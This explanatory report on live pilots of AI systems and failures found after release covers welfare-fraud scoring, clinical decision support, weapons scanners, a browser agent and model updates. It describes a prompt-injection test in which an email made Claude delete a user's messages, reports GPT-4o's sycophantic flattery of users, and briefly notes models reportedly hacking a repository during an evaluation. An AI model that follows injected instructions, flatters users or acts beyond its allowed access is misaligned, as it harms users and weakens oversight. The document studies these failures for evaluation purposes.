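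Random assignment makes the groups in a study comparable with each other, but doesn't make them similar to the people who will later use the system. In the medical study, the participants matched the UK population in age and other characteristics, yet none of them was ill with the condition in the scenario. In the ARIA questionnaire, users said how likely they were to cook the meal the application had planned. Finding out whether they would have cooked it, and whether it would have contained something they were allergic to, would require a pilot in which people really eat the food.

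## Limited live pilots

In a limited live pilot, people act on the system's output and are affected by the results. A few customers would cook the meals the planner suggests, and a few benefit claimants would get advice from the new chatbot. A pilot can therefore reveal harms the earlier tests can't, but only by letting some of them happen. Its designers have to decide how many people to expose, how to notice when something goes wrong, and when to stop.

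### Choices to make before the start

Suppose the state agency wants to try its new benefits chatbot on 500 real cases. If it asks for volunteers, it will mostly get caseworkers who like new software. Say the chatbot gives wrong advice in 5% of cases, the volunteers catch 90% of these mistakes, and their colleagues would catch 60%. In the pilot, 0.5% of clients would get wrong advice. If half of all caseworkers are like the volunteers, the figure after a full rollout would be 1.25%, two and a half times as high. The agency can avoid this error by choosing the caseworkers at random, and it can compare their results with those of the caseworkers it didn't choose.

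The agency also has to limit the damage. It can cap the number of cases, keep the chatbot away from cases in which a mistake would be hard to repair, and have a supervisor check each answer before the client hears it. These precautions make the pilot safer but less informative. If supervisors check every answer in the pilot and only one in ten afterwards, a pilot without harm is weak evidence that later use will be safe. The incident log should therefore include the mistakes that supervisors caught.

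Harm may appear only after a pilot ends, as with the unreported cash gift. The agency could use the chatbot for six weeks and follow the 500 cases for a year, which would catch later harm without exposing new clients for the whole year.

### When to stop

The agency should decide before the pilot starts how many failures will end it, because people who have spent months on a project can usually find a reason to treat the latest failure as an exception. Suppose it sets the limit at ten failures in 500 cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of reaching that limit is 1 minus the sum, for k from 0 to 9, of C(500,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(500 − k).

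| True failure rate | Chance of stopping the pilot | Average number of cases before the pilot ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 498 |
| 2% | 54% | about 440 |
| 3% | 93% | about 330 |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 200 |

The rule works well if the agency considers a 1% failure rate acceptable and 3% unacceptable. At a true rate of 2%, it stops about half of pilots. With a limit of eight failures, the agency would stop 98% of pilots with a true rate of 3%, but also 13% of those with a rate of 1%. All these figures assume that cases are independent, so they overstate the rule's reliability if a few caseworkers account for most of the failures.

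The agency can check the count after every case without changing these probabilities, because the number of failures never goes down. By contrast, under a rule to stop whenever the observed failure rate is above 2%, a single failure in the first 49 cases would end the pilot, and a system with a true rate of 1% has a 39% chance of producing one by then.

The limit on failures should also account for how often current practice fails. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial of 9,691 patients, in which treatment failed in 2.0% of those whose clinicians had no AI. A rule that stops a pilot at ten failures in 500 patients would have stopped ordinary care more than half the time. When the current failure rate is that high, it makes more sense to limit the difference in failure rates between the groups with and without AI.

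Singapore AISI advises evaluators to list failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and to fix and retest the system if any of them occurs even once. For the benefits chatbot, the list might include showing one client's records to another.

### A fraud model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tested its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, more carefully than most cities would have. Caseworkers in the city decide which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city wanted Smart Check to make this selection. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

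*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports analysed the results with the city's help. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people who did not have Dutch nationality.

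The city had chosen to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In Lighthouse's figures for the original model, this was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. Another common measure, the share of a group's flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for non-Dutch ones (33.3%). The results differ because the model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often, but a larger share of those flags was right. If the city had not already chosen a measure, it could have picked whichever gave the answer it preferred.

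To correct the bias, the city reweighted the past cases the model learned from. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants with serious errors in their applications and more weight to Western applicants with such errors. On the old data, the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by MIT Technology Review and its partners, adds that the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

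The live pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. An enforcement officer checked each flag before any full investigation began. The city wanted to know whether the model was unbiased and better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding those applications. It was also biased, now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

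Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A low threshold could explain the additional flags but not the reversal of the bias. Neither account gives a margin of error, so part of the reversal may have been chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 women and 12.3% of 800 men, the ratio would be 1.22, but a gap that large would occur about one time in nine even if the model treated the sexes equally.

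Comparing the model with caseworkers on the same applications would have helped, but according to Lighthouse the city could not do this because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' selection. The MIT Technology Review article says that a person reviewed each application at the same time, though this may refer to the check on flagged applications. The city did have older figures for its caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

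The project team asked for about 12 more months, but in November 2023 the city official responsible ended the pilot, after the city had spent roughly €500,000. The official had good reason to stop, even though, as critics point out, Amsterdam went back to a process it knew to be biased. Nobody had shown that the model was fairer than the caseworkers, and it sent more people to the investigators without being more accurate.

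The researchers in Toronto ran a second silent trial after repairing their kidney model, but Amsterdam went straight from a repair that worked on old data to a live pilot. If staff had again checked the model's flags on new applications without consequences for the applicants, they would probably have noticed the excess of flags and perhaps the new bias.

### Warnings that clinicians ignored

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran a pilot with a much better basis for comparison. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but may then ignore the advice.

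*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that Penda audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool. One had too few notes to assess, and the reviewers found no harmful advice in the other 99. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the tool's advice could still have been harmful. The audit also showed that clinicians often didn't act on good advice. They had to click a button to request advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. In the new version, the checks ran automatically.

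From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, so Penda knew which alerts these clinicians would have received. Penda used the first month to learn and make repairs. It also reviewed every safety report from staff during the pilot.

Observers in the clinics soon noticed that when many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers came too late to be useful. This fault had not appeared in testing, and Penda had to rewrite part of the software. The other problem, found through the comparison, was that the alerts had hardly any effect at first, although Penda considered most of them sound. Penda counted the visits in which the last check was still red, meaning that the clinician had probably not fixed the problem. At the start, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits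 whether or not the clinician could see the alerts.

Penda could not have known this without the shadow mode. A manager who saw that clinicians had resolved more than 60% of visits might have concluded that they were following the tool's advice.

Penda repaired the software and began to coach clinicians. It also appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions at each clinic and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers in responding to red alerts. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the other group. Independent doctors who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group during the main period. A pilot that ended after the first month would have missed most of this benefit, because the reductions were then only 6.4% and 4.3%, and neither was statistically significant.

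The results apply to the tool together with the coaching, which Korom and colleagues name as one of the reasons for success. A clinic that buys only the software should expect less benefit. The visits also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. The study found no significant difference in whether patients felt better eight days later, but only about 40% of patients answered that question.

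Two patients in the safety reports died, one in each group. The one in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels. The tool issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen, but this was in the first month, when clinicians could not reliably see the alerts. Korom and colleagues count the case as a failure to prevent harm, not as harm caused by the tool. That seems right if the clinician never saw an alert. It would be less clear if clinicians already relied on the tool and took not seeing a red alert as reassurance. A log of alerts alone could not show whether that happened.

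The randomised trial that followed at Penda's clinics found better notes but no significant reduction in treatment failures. It also showed that the pilot had not fully solved the problem of ignored warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied red alerts and judged that clinicians had followed 19.5% completely, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. They considered 4.2% of the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The earlier audit covered an older version and all kinds of visits, so the two results don't conflict, but an audit of 100 cases can't rule out much.

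### Weapons scanners in the subway

In the summer of 2024, New York's police tried AI weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The scanners, made by Evolv, look like metal detectors and are supposed to tell weapons from other objects. The city already had results from scanners at a Bronx hospital, and the local news site Hell Gate obtained those results through a records request. Over seven months in 2022, 194,000 people walked through the hospital's scanners, which gave just over 50,000 alarms. About 43,800 of those alarms were false.

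In the subway, the police carried out 2,749 scans. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. The police did not say whether the knives were illegal. Even if all 12 were illegal, 91% of the alarms were false. At the same rate of false alarms per scan, the police would stop about 43,000 unarmed people for every million riders they scanned.

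The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, called the pilot "objectively a failure". The false alarms are better evidence for this view than the lack of guns found, because perhaps nobody who walked through the scanners had a gun. By the rule of three, as many as one rider in 900 could have been carrying a gun and the police could still have found none, even if the scanners detected every gun. It's also impossible to tell from the published figures how many weapons the scanners missed. The police could have measured this by sending officers through with unloaded guns in their bags, without involving any riders.

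The false alarm rate was 4.3% of scans in the subway but about 23% at the hospital. People may carry different things to a hospital, or the police may have made the subway scanners less sensitive, in which case they would also have missed more weapons. The season could matter too. S.T.O.P.'s *Stand By Me* describes the same make of scanner at museums and other New York attractions, where the scanners falsely flagged about one visitor in four on average, and up to 54% on rainy days. S.T.O.P. campaigns against surveillance, so it isn't neutral, but its average is close to the hospital's. The group also saw operators routinely ignore alarms, so frequent false alarms could make the scanners useless even when they detect a real weapon.

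The police published their results in a four-sentence statement two months after the pilot. City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024) reports that the statement followed repeated requests from its reporters. The statement did not include how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners required or how many riders refused. Anyone deciding whether to expand the scheme to a system with millions of riders would need all three figures. At that time, the city had not paid for the pilot or signed a contract with Evolv.

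New York's transit agency, the MTA, is planning another pilot to test cameras at the front of a train that warn the driver about people or objects on the track. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people* that the agency expects to spend $5 million to $10 million. It will remove the equipment when testing ends and only then decide about wider use. This is a useful precaution, since a pilot can otherwise become permanent simply because nobody switches the system off.

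The MTA will face the same statistical problem as the police. In 2021, 68 people died while trespassing on tracks across the whole subway, so one train may encounter very few people on the tracks during the test. The pilot can therefore measure false alarms but not how often the cameras miss someone. To measure misses, the agency could place dummies on a closed section of track.

### A browser agent and its attackers

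Software that uses the web has to deal with people who try to fool it, unlike a camera that watches for people on subway tracks. In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of a browser extension that lets its model Claude click buttons, fill in forms and read email for the user. The main hazard is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In one test, an email contained instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

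Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports the results of 123 such tests, based on 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. The safeguards cut the success rate of four separate browser-specific attacks from 35.7% to zero. The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a product.

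The 11.2% figure is not a forecast of how many tasks would go wrong, because most web pages contain no attack. The tests also used an autonomous mode, whereas the pilot's users had to confirm risky actions such as purchases by default. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and blocked financial and some other sites. It asked for people who were comfortable with the risk and did not use the browser for anything safety-critical or sensitive. These limits were sensible, but they also excluded the users attackers would most want to target.

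The pilot was too small to show how dangerous the attacks were. Suppose each user gives the agent 50 tasks, and one task in 10,000 leads it to a page with an attack. The 1,000 users would encounter about five attacks in total. If each attack has an 11.2% chance of success, there is a 57% chance that none succeeds. At the same rates, about 560 attacks would succeed among a million users. The true number could be much higher, because attackers have far more reason to write attacks for a product with a million users than for one with 1,000. Replay, silent trials and pilots all miss these additional attacks because they record only those that people have already thought worth making.

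Anthropic seems to have understood this, because it based its later decisions on simulated attacks. In November 2025 it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports tests with an automated attacker given 100 attempts in each setting, and states that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". In 2026 the company extended access to all paid plans and let Claude act without asking for approval each time, while another model checked every action.

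By then, no attack in the original test succeeded against the newer models, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one written by professional red teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with all safeguards on, 0.3% of these attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The harder test also casts doubt on the decision to widen access in November 2025, when Anthropic introduced Opus 4.5. The new attacks succeeded against that model 16.7% of the time, even with the best safeguards of that month. Users may not have been harmed, but the earlier reassuring score had depended on how skilled the attacker in the test was.

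### Early access without measurement

Anthropic hoped that the pilot would reveal new attacks and real examples of unsafe behaviour. It lists monitoring of real use among the sources of its attack library, so the pilot may have helped it discover faults. But Anthropic's announcements don't give the number of attacks that users encountered, how many succeeded, or how often users approved an action they should have refused, so outsiders can't use the pilot to estimate these risks. They also don't include any result that would have delayed the wider release.

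Companies often release a new product to a small group first, as a preview or beta. Limiting access reduces the possible damage, even if the company measures nothing. To learn how often the product fails, the company also has to know how many tasks people gave it and check a random sample of them. If the company waits for complaints about an email agent, it will hear about deleted emails but not about emails the agent secretly forwarded to someone else.

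The choice of users can make some risks impossible to observe. A company worried about misuse might first offer a powerful model to organisations it trusts. This gives defenders time to prepare, but these organisations are also the users least likely to misuse the model. If the company sees no misuse during this period, it has learned almost nothing about what the general public would do.

### Novelty and sponsors

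Even users who weren't chosen for their enthusiasm may behave differently in a pilot, because they know they are being watched and the system is new. At Penda, most clinicians in the AI group left fewer and fewer alerts unresolved, but those who had responded worst began to slip back before the seven-week main period ended. Seven weeks is too short to show how the others would have behaved after a year without rankings and encouragement.

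Surveying users is a poor substitute for running a longer pilot. All the clinicians who answered Penda's survey said AI Consult had improved their care, and 75% said it had done so substantially. But only 36 of the 57 clinicians in the AI group answered, and those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to respond.

The people in charge of a pilot often want it to succeed. On the day New York's scanner pilot began, Mayor Eric Adams said, "This is good technology", according to ABC News' *New York City turns to AI-powered scanners*. In late August, before the police had published any results, he called the programme "very impressive", ArcaMax reports. Amsterdam was more careful but still announced the benefits too early. Its *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register states that the model can judge which applications deserve investigation better than a staff member can,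 although this was one of the things the pilot was supposed to find out.

A sponsor can also influence the analysis. OpenAI, which makes the model in AI Consult, paid for the Penda study, selected the doctors who rated the notes, and helped to analyse and report the results. The raters did not know which visits had involved AI, which limits the scope for bias. Park and colleagues, who then worked for IBM, recommend that developers ideally should not evaluate their own tools, especially in later stages. The follow-up trial at Penda came closer to this standard because researchers from outside the company led it and experts decided which patients' treatment had failed. Its less favourable result doesn't prove that the first study was biased, because the first study rated notes while the trial measured treatment failure within 14 days, and better notes don't necessarily make patients healthier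 in that time.

Sponsors don't always err on the side of optimism, and cancelling a pilot can be as convenient as continuing it. The official who ended Smart Check later said it would have been very difficult for him to justify a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm. Nobody had asked him to justify the caseworkers' bias in the same way. A stopping rule that compares the system with current practice would require officials to consider both the algorithm's bias and the caseworkers'.

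### Consent and its limits

People who join a pilot can accept its risks only for themselves. The users in Anthropic's pilot joined a waiting list and knew that the agent might follow an attacker's instructions. But if an attacker makes the agent forward a user's emails, that also exposes the people who wrote them, and they never agreed to the risk. Anthropic reduced this risk by asking people with sensitive setups not to take part.

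At Penda, clinicians used the AI, but patients bore most of the risk. In about 78% of eligible visits in the pilot, the patient had agreed to a general form that let the clinics use their anonymised data for research. An ethics committee decided that the study needed no further permission because it didn't change the care patients would receive in the rollout anyway. This reasoning is questionable, since the rollout was itself a trial of a new tool. Patients who refused kept their data out of the analysis, but presumably some of them still saw a clinician who was using AI Consult. In the later trial, researchers asked patients for consent, and only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined, so the pilot would probably have lost few patients by asking.

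Asking each applicant for consent would not have solved the problem in Amsterdam, because people who need money for food can't easily refuse a condition that the welfare office attaches to their application. If they could refuse without disadvantage, those with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse, and the pilot would no longer test fraud detection. The subway pilot had a similar difficulty, because riders could refuse the scan but many had no other practical way to get to work. The Legal Aid Society (2024) threatened to sue and objected that the scanners treated every New Yorker as a suspect.

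When individual consent can't work, the organisers can ask people who represent those affected. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The committee persuaded the city to drop some of the model's inputs, such as age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, and that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

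The strongest argument for live pilots is that some harms can't be found any other way. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can really be determined only after it has occurred. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, told the reporters in Amsterdam that any solution requires trial and error, and that "You have to pay that cost." He also asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers. If nobody may test a new system on real applicants, those applicants remain subject to the old one, whose biases may be just as bad.

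In Amsterdam's pilot, officials would benefit if the model succeeded, while welfare applicants might have to open their bank accounts to an investigator. This imbalance gives a pilot's organisers duties beyond what the law requires. They should first run every useful test that puts nobody at risk, and give the people affected a quick way to have a human reverse a mistake. Amsterdam partly provided this through a second check by an enforcement officer. The organisers should also tell people about the pilot, repair any damage at their own expense and publish the results, including bad ones. Amsterdam let outsiders examine its failure in unusual detail, so other cities can learn from the pilot without repeating it on their own welfare applicants.

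## Failures that appeared only after release

Amsterdam's fraud model failed in a pilot, so the city never adopted it. Other systems passed their tests and then failed in general use. In each case, perhaps nobody tested for the fault, or somebody noticed it and the developer released the system anyway. The fault may also have been too rare to show up in the test, or it may have arisen later because the software or its users changed. Outsiders can tell these explanations apart only if they know what the developer tested, and for most failures they don't.

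### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

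OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that the update had passed. The company ran benchmarks of mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, but also covered questions about suicide and health. Staff experts talked at length with the model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions. It looked at how often they gave replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which version they preferred side by side, and how much they used the model.

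The benchmark results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The experts did not identify sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against good test results and released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

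A larger A/B test would not have revealed the model's tendency to endorse bad ideas, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. Suppose some users write that they have stopped taking their medication because they feel better, and 60% of them would give a thumbs-up to congratulations but only 40% to advice to call a doctor. Training on these ratings makes the model congratulate users more often, and the A/B test shows an improvement, however many users take part. To find the fault, someone would have had to read a sample of the conversations and count how often the model endorsed a bad idea.

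OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including the new reward, had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had tested the combined model before release, but those tests did not measure sycophancy.

How reliable a warning the experts' unease was depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI doesn't give that figure, so this case doesn't show that it should always follow their instincts. If they have doubts about four updates in five, their doubts are weak evidence about any one of them. OpenAI describes its choice as one between releasing the update and withholding it, but it could also have asked the experts what felt off and spent a few days writing a test for it.

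After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a release, even if the A/B test looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. For some releases, it also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback. Their comments would be an improvement on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but volunteers may like flattery as much as other users do.

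### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, tested its sepsis model for accuracy, but used a questionable definition of the disease. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan, reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays.

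Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Since about 7% of the stays involved sepsis, these rates imply that the model flagged roughly 7,000 stays, nearly one in five, and that more than 6,000 of these were false alarms. A nurse who checked every alarm would still have had to find most of the sepsis cases without the model's help.

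Epic disputed the study, and much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Billing codes also don't record the hour sepsis began, so a test based on them can count a warning as correct even if it came too late.

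The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which made this problem worse. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so she learns little from a high score after the order.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model found AUROC scores from 0.47 to 0.83. The model performed as advertised in some places and no better than chance in others, so a hospital could not rely on anyone else's figure. A hospital could have measured the model's performance on its own patients with a fairly short silent trial. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, 1,000 stays would include about 70 cases. If the model caught 23 of them, the 95% interval for the share it catches would run from about 23% to 45%, which is narrow enough to show that it misses most cases.

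Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the results were close to or better than those from Epic's own tests, which had given 0.83 to 0.86. The first version ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

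The new version still produces many false alarms. When the researchers set the alarm threshold at each health system to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would receive 21 to 35 alerts for every case that began within the next 12 hours. That threshold also varied widely, from 14 out of 100 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more than 40% of cases.

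Even the 60% figure leaves out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the figure to about 42%. That count is harsh, because no model could have warned doctors much earlier about patients who arrived with sepsis, but a hospital should know that the model won't help with them.

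The alerts were also live during the study, which could have made the model look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt both orders. The sepsis rate at each site stayed about the same as before, so this effect was probably small. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives.

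As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Four years on, the Michigan study seems to have had little effect on the organisations still using the first version, although that version may work well at some of them.

### Faults that arrived with updates

Developers of chatbots and coding agents keep changing the software around the model, so their users can't expect the same system from one day to the next, as a hospital can when it tests a model before adopting it. Anthropic has described in unusual detail two series of faults that arose from such changes, and has explained which tests missed them. The faults made answers worse and annoyed users, but Anthropic reports no injuries.

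Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the first series of failures. On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. It affected 0.8% of requests. Anthropic normally checked changes by running benchmarks, having engineers do spot checks, and releasing to a small "canary" group first, but none of these revealed the problem.

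The misrouting was probably too rare to show up clearly in benchmark scores. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 800 right. If eight questions (0.8%) went to the wrong servers and the model got them all wrong, its score would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The actual effect would have been even smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

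On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong servers. For some, this happened repeatedly, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first. Other users noticed nothing, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

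Another fault in the series came from a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip. The fault sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word. Whether this happened depended on how many requests the chip processed together and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the fault in December 2024 with a repair for a related problem. In August 2025 its engineers removed that repair because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

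The second series, in spring 2026, affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
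- On 26 March, it changed the software to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. When the company later ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a drop of 3%, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

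In the first case, the tests correctly predicted that answers would get slightly worse, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. A pilot in which some users chose between the two settings might have corrected that mistake, but more benchmarks would not have.

The bug in the second case got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, which the tests apparently did not cover. Staff were less likely to notice it because many used a different version from the public one, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most of their sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version.

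### What the published record leaves out

These accounts exist because users complained and the companies decided to explain what had happened. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. When a company's test catches a fault before release, the company normally fixes it and publishes nothing, so published accounts heavily overrepresent the faults that tests missed.

Published accounts of failures can show how tests miss faults, but not how often, because companies may publish different shares of their misses. Suppose one company's tests catch 95 of 100 faults and it publishes all five misses, while another company's tests catch only 50 and it publishes two of its 50 misses. Anyone who counted published failures would think the second company's tests were better, and would in effect penalise the first for its openness.

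Hospitals and public bodies publish more of the problems they catch before release than companies do, as with the Toronto kidney model and Amsterdam's pilot. This could make silent trials and pilots seem more effective than company benchmarks, when part of the difference is in what each group reports.

The opposite bias is that unreported harms don't appear at all. Users quickly notice absurd flattery or an agent that forgets its task. They are much less likely to notice a wrong statement about benefits that sounds right, like the advice not to report a cash gift. Some of the harm from sycophancy also goes unreported. A person whom the chatbot encouraged to do something foolish may have given it a thumbs-up, so the complaints probably came more from people the flattery irritated than from those it harmed most.

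Privacy makes unreported faults harder to find. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. There are good reasons for this, but it means that engineers mostly see problems users already recognise. Bengio and colleagues note that many cases of deliberate misuse, such as fraud and blackmail, are on record, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

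For some prominent failures, outsiders cannot tell whether a test missed the problem or nobody ran one, because the developer's tests are not public. Even a regulator may have to open an investigation to learn what a company assessed. In January 2026 the European Commission began to investigate whether the social network X had properly assessed the risks of adding functions of the chatbot Grok, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A list of failures after release also leaves out harm done by the tests themselves, as when OpenAI's models hacked the AI repository Hugging Face during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

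### Better tests or closer monitoring

The table classifies the cases for which enough of the testing record is public.

| Failure | Had the developer tested for it? | Did anyone see it before release? | Was it too rare for the tests? | Did a later change matter? | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | No | Some experts felt that something was off | No | No | About 5 days |
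| Epic's first sepsis model | Yes, with billing codes | Not as far as is known | No | No, but results varied by hospital | Since 2018, and still in use in 2025 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Only through general quality tests | No | Yes, at first | Yes, it made the fault far more common | At least 30 days |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Yes | Yes, and Anthropic accepted it | No | No | 34 days |
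| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Only through general software tests | No | It occurred only after an idle hour | No | 15 days |
| Word limits in Claude Code | Yes, with too few tests | No | No | No | 4 days |

Most of these entries suggest that developers chose their tests badly and could choose better ones. Michigan's researchers needed only ordinary hospital records to find the weakness in Epic's model. Anthropic found the effect of the word limits as soon as it ran more tests. When it gave Claude Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 the faulty code for deleting reasoning, along with the other code they needed to understand it, only Opus 4.7 found the bug. An audit of replayed conversations would probably have caught calculator hacking too.

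One objection is that all of this is hindsight. Once people know about a fault, they can nearly always think of a test that would have caught it, but that test may not catch the next one. OpenAI's later experience supports this objection. By the time of GPT-5.4, the company's replay method covered the encouragement of emotional dependence, which is closely related to sycophancy, but it failed to predict the sharp rise in this behaviour.

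Adding tests also adds false alarms. If each of 100 tests has a 5% chance of failing a harmless update, that update will fail five of them on average. The 3% drop that Anthropic found appeared in only one of its broader tests, so it could have been chance, although this is less likely because two models showed it. Anthropic could reasonably act on weak evidence because it only had to delete an instruction. A company that had to postpone a whole model would want to repeat the test first.

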